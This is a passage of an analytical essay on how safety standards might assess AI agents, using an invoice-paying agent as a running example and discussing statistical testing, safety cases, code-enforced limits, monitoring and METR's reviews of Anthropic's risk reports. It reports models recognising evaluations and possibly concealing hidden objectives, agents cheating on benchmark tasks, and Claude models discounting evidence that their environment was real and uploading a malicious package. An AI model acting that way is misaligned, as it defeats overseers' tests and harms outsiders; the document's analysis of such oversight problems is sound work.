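Butler and Finelli point out that the calculation needs a constant failure rate. If programmers repair the software after a failure, they have, strictly speaking, created a new program with no track record. Suppose the firm pays 500 invoices a month and the supplier updates the agent every two months. No version handles more than 1,000 invoices, so even a perfect record could show only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%.

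A laboratory can process 3,000 test invoices much faster than the firm can, and could repeat the whole test for each version. But the laboratory has to know when the version has changed, and a supplier that rents its model from another company may not know this itself.

### NIST's advice on benchmarks

NIST addressed some of these problems in two documents in early 2026. In January it published a draft of AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

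*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its accuracy across all similar questions. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. When NIST tested 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

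The firm needs to know the system's generalised accuracy, because it will never receive the laboratory's invoices. But generalised accuracy only covers invoices similar to those in the test, so it would not have revealed the problem with the builders' handwriting.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability. In their tests it usually gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares two tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about tables, the models performed fairly consistently when a question was repeated but did much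 better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, their performance varied less between questions but was less consistent on each one. A laboratory with money for more testing would therefore gain more from writing new questions for the first task and from extra runs on the second.

NIST lets evaluators choose a method that suits their purpose and asks them to disclose their assumptions. That is reasonable in a guide for researchers, but a standard with a pass mark would have to specify the method. Otherwise, two laboratories could calculate different intervals from the same results and reach opposite verdicts. A standard for agents may also have to settle other questions. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the scaffold, and refers readers to AI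 800-2 and other documents.

### Field data and prior evidence

Records from real use automatically have the right operational profile, and they keep growing after release. NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. But field data can require assumptions that laboratory tests don't need. For example, Waymo's comparison for injuries of any severity relies on an estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. The assumption makes little difference in this case, since without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

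The invoice firm has a harder problem because some of its agent's errors go unreported. It usually learns of a misdirected payment when the supplier complains, but nobody complains when the agent pays a forged invoice. A year with no recorded fraud could therefore mean that the agent performed very well or that nobody checked its payments.

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of tests needed. For example, the supplier may have a good record with an earlier version, or may have removed the agent's power to change bank details. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results by starting from a degree of belief and updating it, but an optimistic starting belief produces an optimistic conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, use a conservative version of the method to avoid this. The assessor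 states only a belief that they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the rate is higher, it is just above the firm's limit of 1 in 1,000. About 830 tests without a failure would then make the assessor 95% sure that the agent is within the limit. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 3,270. The 95% here is a degree of belief about the agent, so it is not quite the same as 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule.

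Critics can fairly object that when assessors use prior evidence, one assessor can require four times as many tests as another for the same agent, and that suppliers have an incentive to encourage more favourable assumptions about its reliability. A standard could specify which kinds of evidence count and how much, but then its committee would be making the judgement instead of the assessor. If assessors ignored prior evidence, however, a carefully restricted agent would need as many tests as a hastily built one.

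Prior evidence helps most with moderate reliability targets like the firm's. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. With a target of one failure in a billion hours, nearly all of an assessor's final confidence would have to come from what they believed before the first test.

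## What can a standard require when testing cannot settle the matter?

Airliners and chemical plants already depend on software that nobody could test for a billion hours, so the people who approve it must rely mostly on other evidence. A standard can instead require developers to follow a rigorous process, build limits around the system that hold however it behaves, argue in writing that it is safe, or release it in stages and monitor the results.

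### Rigour of process

IEC 61508 covers safety functions, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The developer works out how much risk the function has to remove, which determines its safety integrity level. The level sets a target for dangerous failures and determines which techniques the software developers should use. The table gives two examples from the 2010 edition.

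| Safety integrity level | Target for a function that is rarely called on | Formal methods for specifying the software | AI for correcting faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails fewer than 1 in 10 times | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| 2 | Fails fewer than 1 in 100 times | Recommended | Not recommended |
| 3 | Fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 times | Recommended | Not recommended |
| 4 | Fails fewer than 1 in 10,000 times | Highly recommended | Not recommended |

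Engineers can calculate whether the hardware meets its target, because parts such as relays fail at random, at rates known from experience. Software has no such rate to look up, because a software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure every time the same conditions recur. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives an example technique for the hardware calculation, while its worked examples for software show how to apply tables of techniques.

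An assessor therefore asks for the development plan, the specification, the review records and the test results, and compares the team's techniques with the tables. A team that skipped a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. If everything is in order, the assessor knows the team worked in a way that experienced engineers associate with few mistakes. But no formula connects the techniques to the failure targets, and a team could use them all and still misunderstand what the valve is for. The tables also go out of date. A University of Edinburgh lecture, *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), describes many of the techniques in Part 7 as outdated.

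Machine learning causes a more basic problem because many of the techniques assume that a person wrote the program and that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore instructions hidden in invoices".

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, sorts AI components into three classes. Class I components, perhaps a small decision tree, can meet existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II components, but developers can identify the required properties and find ways to demonstrate them. Nobody knows of adequate methods for class III. The report also grades how the AI is used, from making safety decisions to being separated well enough that it cannot affect safety. A language model that decides alone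 whether an invoice is genuine would probably belong in class III, and the practical remedy is to give the safety decision to a conventional component.

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025.

Car makers have had a more usable document since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. It extends two road vehicle standards, one on malfunctions and one on harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify what its training and test data must contain, and build an argument that the component meets those requirements. For a pedestrian detector, an assessor could check whether the data specification mentions wheelchairs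 and whether the data contain enough of them. The document doesn't set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. It is also provisional, because a publicly available specification lasts three years and can be renewed only once, after which ISO must withdraw it or convert it into a more permanent document.

### Limits outside the model

If an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, the firm can restrict what the agent can do. It could provide a payment tool that rejects payments to accounts not on an approved list, payments above €10,000, and payments that would take the day's total above €50,000. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so the agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one.

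An assessor would try to pay €10,000 and then €10,000.01, try an unlisted account, read the code, and check that the agent has no password that lets it bypass the tool. If every check passes, the firm knows, as it could not from any number of test invoices, that it cannot lose more than €50,000 a day through the tool, whatever the agent reads.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 rules for three agents, which handled airline bookings, a car's controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the rules (74%) in this way. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of them. The other five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where information flows.

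The researchers then ran the agents with and without the checks. Even without them, the agents had the full rules in their instructions. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
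| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations of these rules fell to zero with the checks, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every action that would count as one. More interestingly, the agents didn't become less useful. The gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, but the airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gain could easily be luck. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agents improved because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining what was wrong and can try again instead of finishing with the wrong result.

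The 74% is probably not typical of what companies want from their agents. Hong and colleagues took two of their rulebooks from the few agent benchmarks that state checkable rules, and had language models write the medical one. The remaining rules governed tone, prohibited inventing facts, required steps in a certain order, or called for common sense. Some of these can be rewritten so that code can check them. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That is easy to verify, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who asks for "my money back".

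Limits also fail when they permit something harmful. A dishonest supplier already on the approved list could send five false invoices for €9,999 every day without breaking any of the firm's rules.

A limit works only if it is actually in place. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Both explanations matter for a standard, because the assessor should have checked the connection and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it noticed that the systems were real.

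### A safety case for the invoice agent

The firm now has test results, some limits and a clerk who checks changes of bank details. Somebody has to work out whether these are enough together, since none is enough alone. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, is a standard for assessing safety cases, which are arguments that a product is acceptably safe. It lists the topics a safety case must address and common mistakes in addressing them, and it requires an assessor independent of the developers. The developer must also choose indicators to track after release that would reveal false assumptions. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

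The main claim for the invoice agent might be that fraudulent changes of bank details will cost the firm less than €1,000 a year on average. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts a year. Both figures are invented, as before.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts on the approved list | Code review and permission tests | Can the agent edit the list? |
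| The agent passes on at most 1% of fraudulent requests to change an account | Tests with 2,000 doctored invoices | Do the tests resemble the forgeries that this firm receives? |
| The clerk, who phones the supplier, stops 95% of the requests passed on | Clerks caught 57 of 60 planted requests | Did the clerks know that it was an exercise? |
| A successful fraud costs at most €10,000 | The cap in the payment tool | Could several payments go out before anyone notices? |

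Of the 100 attempts, one gets past the agent and has a 5% chance of getting past the clerk. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × €10,000, or €500 a year, so the claim appears to hold by a wide margin.

But the calculation assumes that the clerk's chance of being fooled doesn't depend on whether the agent was. A forgery good enough to deceive the agent may include a false phone number for the supplier, which the clerk then dials. If every forgery that fools the agent also fools the clerk, the expected loss is €10,000 a year, ten times the limit. An assessor who saw only the four pieces of evidence might miss this assumption, but it is easier to find in the written argument because the multiplication is written out.

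Accepting a safety case means that a competent outsider looked for flaws in the argument and was satisfied, though another outsider might not have been. Assessors can easily agree on whether a safety case discusses false phone numbers, but they may disagree on whether the discussion is good enough, so UL 4600 is only partly assessable.

Safety cases fail worst when they are written to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had recently been completed. The official review found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open", and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years.

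### Monitoring and staged release

A firm that doubts its own argument can begin with small stakes. For the first three months, the clerk approves every payment that the agent prepares. If the clerk finds no mistakes in 1,500 invoices, at 500 a month, the zero-failure rule puts the agent's failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. The agent may then pay invoices of up to €1,000 without approval. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it would make about one bad payment a month, costing at most €1,000, which the firm can afford while it gathers evidence for the next stage. If the agent made two bad payments in a month, it would return to the first stage.

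An assessor can verify much of this. They can check whether the firm has written down the stages and the conditions for moving between them. They can also plant a false payment in the records and time how long the firm takes to notice it and stop the agent. Passing this test shows that the firm can detect and contain failures of the kind planted.

The evidence from the early stages may be misleading, though. Fraudsters have little reason to attack while a clerk must approve every payment, and a clerk who has approved 1,400 correct payments may have stopped checking them. Monitoring also works poorly for immediate and irreversible harm, since that harm may already have happened by the time the first failure is recorded.

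NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), contains no requirements that a firm could meet. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Unsolved problems include detecting gradual changes in behaviour, keeping logs across many computers, getting companies to share information about incidents, and deciding how often to monitor.

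Monitors can fail unnoticed too. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A standard for monitoring should therefore require regular tests of the monitor, like the daily instrument check in helmet testing.

Repeated assessment also shifts the assessor's focus from a single model to the whole company. METR (2026) considers periodic company-wide reviews much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

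### Can tests rule out a hidden objective?

Rao and colleagues mention another reason for monitoring: some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that no behavioural test can establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during tests produces the same record as a model that has none. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded properties, such as bias or robustness to a specified set of attacks. The firm's 1% limit on hidden instructions is of this type.

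How much a clean test result lowers the chance of a hidden objective depends on how likely the model is to reveal one when tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in any one test with probability *s*. After *n* independent tests with no sign of the objective, the odds that it exists are multiplied by (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 1%, 300 clean tests reduce the chance from 10% to about 0.5%. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, *s* is zero, and the chance stays at 10% however many tests are run.

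The claim is therefore correct only if concealment is perfect, and too strong otherwise. Whether concealment is perfect depends on how capable the model is, which tests can partly reveal, for example by measuring how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. But a model good enough at concealment could deliberately do badly on such a test. And if a model slips up only in one unusual kind of situation, the tests would be far from independent.

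The other half of the title, about what governance "now demands", is less convincing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to prove that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, and they checked only four of the 21 laws and other documents in their inventory against the original text. Their advice to lawmakers is more convincing. A law should specify which claims it accepts behavioural evidence for, and should treat claims about bounded abilities differently from claims that something hidden is absent.

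They also want evidence from inside the model. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise deceptive responses. It caught 95% to 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 responses it flagged would be honest. The probe also needed access to the model's internals, which outside assessors rarely get.

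Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model to see whether the behaviour depends on them, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the analysis on sealed hardware, against minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome, pass or fail. This has most of the elements of an assessable requirement. But the pilot's example is whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which ordinary tests can already measure. The pilot excludes claims that cannot be decided on a set of held-out cases, and "this model has no hidden objective" is hard to restate as a claim that can.

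According to the paper, the strongest objection is that probes may prove as fragile as behavioural tests, since a developer could train a model so that its internal states look right. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes that harder. The paper recommends that governments ask developers to provide evidence for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

### An outside check of a real argument

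Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages, shows what arguing for such a claim involves. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case. According to the contents list, eight claims support the assessment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some forms of misalignment did exist. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same problem about tests in an earlier report. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic had moved its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

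Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that were left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

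A verdict of "low risk, confirmed" would have left out nearly everything useful in that review. If the low-risk conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing else at the company gets worse. The doubt about the methods is also serious, because finding no problems is little reassurance if nobody has tested whether the methods can detect them.

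Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If the company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, the threshold isn't yet assessable.

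Outside review can still improve an argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Deciding on imperfect evidence

Defenders of safety cases reply that regulators have never had certainty. Aviation and medicine also rely on incomplete tests and expert argument, and their regulators approve products with conditions, restrict them or withdraw them as evidence comes in. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which aircraft and medical devices operate, and that advanced AI doesn't yet have comparable limits. This distinction is fair for a model with open access to the internet, but less persuasive for the invoice agent, because the payment tool provides a similar limit.

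AI control researchers go further and design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be misaligned. A developer using this approach tries to show that even a misaligned model could not do serious damage, and so doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a complement, but point out that it limits the risk only while the safeguards work.

Both replies support limiting an agent's powers to what the evidence about it justifies. If a supplier has only test results, its agent might be allowed only to prepare payments for a clerk to approve. With verified limits as well, the agent could pay small invoices alone, and a year of monitored use might justify larger ones. The firm would then lose a limited amount of money if it misjudged the agent's reliability. This approach works less well for a model whose worst failure is catastrophic, because that failure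 may not appear while the stakes are small.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" or "audit" claims about losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. A model may also have learned during training to do well on alignment benchmarks without becoming safer. Cotra argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and wants companies to publish the evidence itself. A standard could require a developer to publish, for each claim, the evidence behind it and a result that would prove it wrong. Assessors could then agree on whether the developer had done this even if they disagreed about the risk.

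## Why are agents harder to write standards for than models or ordinary software?

Published evidence about an agent is useful only if readers know which agent it describes. A version number usually identifies ordinary software. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, so two laboratories with the same file can test the same model. An agent also has a scaffold, tools, permissions and often a memory, which different companies may control. For the invoice agent, an AI company runs the model, the supplier writes the scaffold, the bank maintains the payment tool, and the firm's staff grant the permissions.

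### An object that keeps changing

Suppose the AI company updates the model every two months, the supplier adjusts the agent's instructions every week, and the agent adds a note to its memory after every invoice. A laboratory that needs three weeks for its tests would report on a configuration that no longer exists. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that developers should record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. But it can be hard to tell what a change affects. If the bank renames a field in its payment tool, a conventional program will probably stop with an error, while an agent may guess incorrectly what the new field means.

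The parts can also fail together when each seems to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The search tool found a relevant document and the model described it accurately, so testing them separately might miss the problem.

Safety tests of the model also cannot replace tests of the agent. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research showing that models that refuse harmful requests in text do not reliably refuse them when using tools. A model might decline to explain how to do something harmful but then do it when given the tools.

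Agents are also hard to write laws for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. These assumptions are a poor fit for an agent that its supplier, its buyer and a bank can all change.

### What counts as a good result?

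A test of a model often has an answer key, but an agent changes things in the world, and more than one outcome may be acceptable. If a firm tells its agent to settle a dispute over a builder's invoice, the agent could pay part of the invoice, ask for a corrected one or pass the matter to a clerk. Two experienced accountants might disagree about which was best.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed *τ-bench* to avoid this problem. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the company's database would be correct, and revised the instructions after trial runs to remove ambiguities. A program can then mark the agent by comparing its final database with the correct one. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks and still break a rule. For example, it could process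 a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and the program would miss this because the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asked.

Harm can also come from a side effect. An agent might pay the right supplier the right amount, but first email the firm's whole list of bank details to a stranger to check one of them. The agent would pass a test that looked only at payments. The firm's own test compares the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. Such a list is manageable when the agent has a few tools, but nobody could write a complete one for an agent with a web browser.

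Testers must also decide how to score an agent that stops and asks for help. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behaviour if the agent lacked the information to continue, but a benchmark that counts only finished tasks would treat it as a failure.

Researchers seldom write such choices down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 (61%) state no requirement and rely on agents following common sense. Another 19 set only a goal, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining the term. Five contain checkable rules for everything the agent does, and two contain them for individual tasks. The remaining five were unclear.

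Common sense can be inconsistent. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing "considering recent discussions". In another, it is supposed to answer the same question when it is worded "after assessing recent discussions". Hong and colleagues had hoped to infer the rules behind tests like these, but no single rule fits both tasks.

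Researchers can still use such a benchmark to compare agents, but a certification body could hardly fail a supplier for breaking a rule that nobody had written. The survey may overstate the problem, because benchmarks reflect what interests researchers, and companies' private contracts may be more precise.

### Ninety-nine per cent per step

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the task. Its chance of succeeding at a task of *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps.

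| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A threshold that sounds strict for a model answering one question can therefore be far too low for an agent.

Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation implies. If an agent corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. But if it records the wrong supplier at step 3, every later check may rely on that record and miss the error. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of an agent system's components unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

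Setting the threshold for whole tasks would be safer, but it makes testing slow. Showing a success rate above 99% takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and each task might take the agent hours.

### Equal averages

Even a success rate for whole tasks doesn't measure whether an agent's failures are predictable, which buyers need to know. Suppose two invoice agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always handles nine types of invoice correctly and always gets the tenth, foreign-currency invoices, wrong. The other has a 90% chance of success with every type. With the first agent, the firm could send only the foreign-currency invoices to its clerk, but with the second, the clerk would have to check every invoice.

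Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k that separates the two. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. With eight attempts, the first agent scores 90% and the second scores 0.9⁸, or 43%. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs:

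C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Eight successes in ten runs, for example, give a pass^4 of 70/210, or 33%.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

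A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or just that it isn't very good. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to South-East Asian languages, therefore divides pass^k by the average score for single attempts. For eight attempts, the ratio is 1 for the invoice agent that fails only on foreign currency, 0.48 for the other invoice agent, and about 0.41 for GPT-4o.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve measures covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the tools' data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

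Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on the others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were not much more consistent between runs, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

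The study used two benchmarks with only one scaffold for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Its score for consistent outcomes averages (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended to separate reliability from ability, so a standard that used this score would also need a minimum accuracy.

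### Half the time or four times in five

METR measures success by the length of the task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these estimates from METR's data:

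| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's horizon at the 50% threshold but a shorter one at 80%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this reversal might be chance, but it shows how the choice of threshold could change which agent a buyer prefers.

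According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), both horizons come from a single curve fitted to each model's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The two figures for Claude Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8. The model can do a 17-hour task half the time, but extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of between three and four minutes.

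Those minutes are only rough estimates. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so METR's curve is a poor guide in that range. Still, a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know its 99% horizon, which existing tests can't measure.

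The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, doubling about every four months. The 80% horizon is between five and six times shorter, so at that pace it reaches any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does. Agents are therefore becoming more reliable at tasks of a fixed length, although Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. All three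 would have passed a 10% threshold, which would have been ambitious in October 2025. A client using even the best of these agents would still have to find out which projects it got wrong.

### What if the agent cheats?

An agent can pass a test by cheating, so the decision rule must cover that case, whereas a bicycle helmet either keeps peak acceleration below 300 g or doesn't. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

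If a safety standard counts cheating as failure, assessors have to detect the cheating. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then examine. Two laboratories could follow this procedure and still disagree about whether an agent found a clever shortcut or cheated.

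People's judgement matters even more in open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful. This result is informative, but another laboratory would need equally expert judges to repeat the test.

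### Tests that affect the real world

To test an agent, a laboratory must give it something to act on, such as a payment system. A dummy system prevents real losses but may behave differently from the bank's. Testing on the bank's own system avoids that problem, but the agent's mistakes can then cause real losses.

Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests had real consequences. In one of the four cases Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Standards writers would have to decide in advance how to score a model that behaves this way after testers have told it that it is in a simulation, and how to protect people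 who never agreed to take part.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which many customers use agents.

Those conditions can matter a great deal. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, it improved greatly in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

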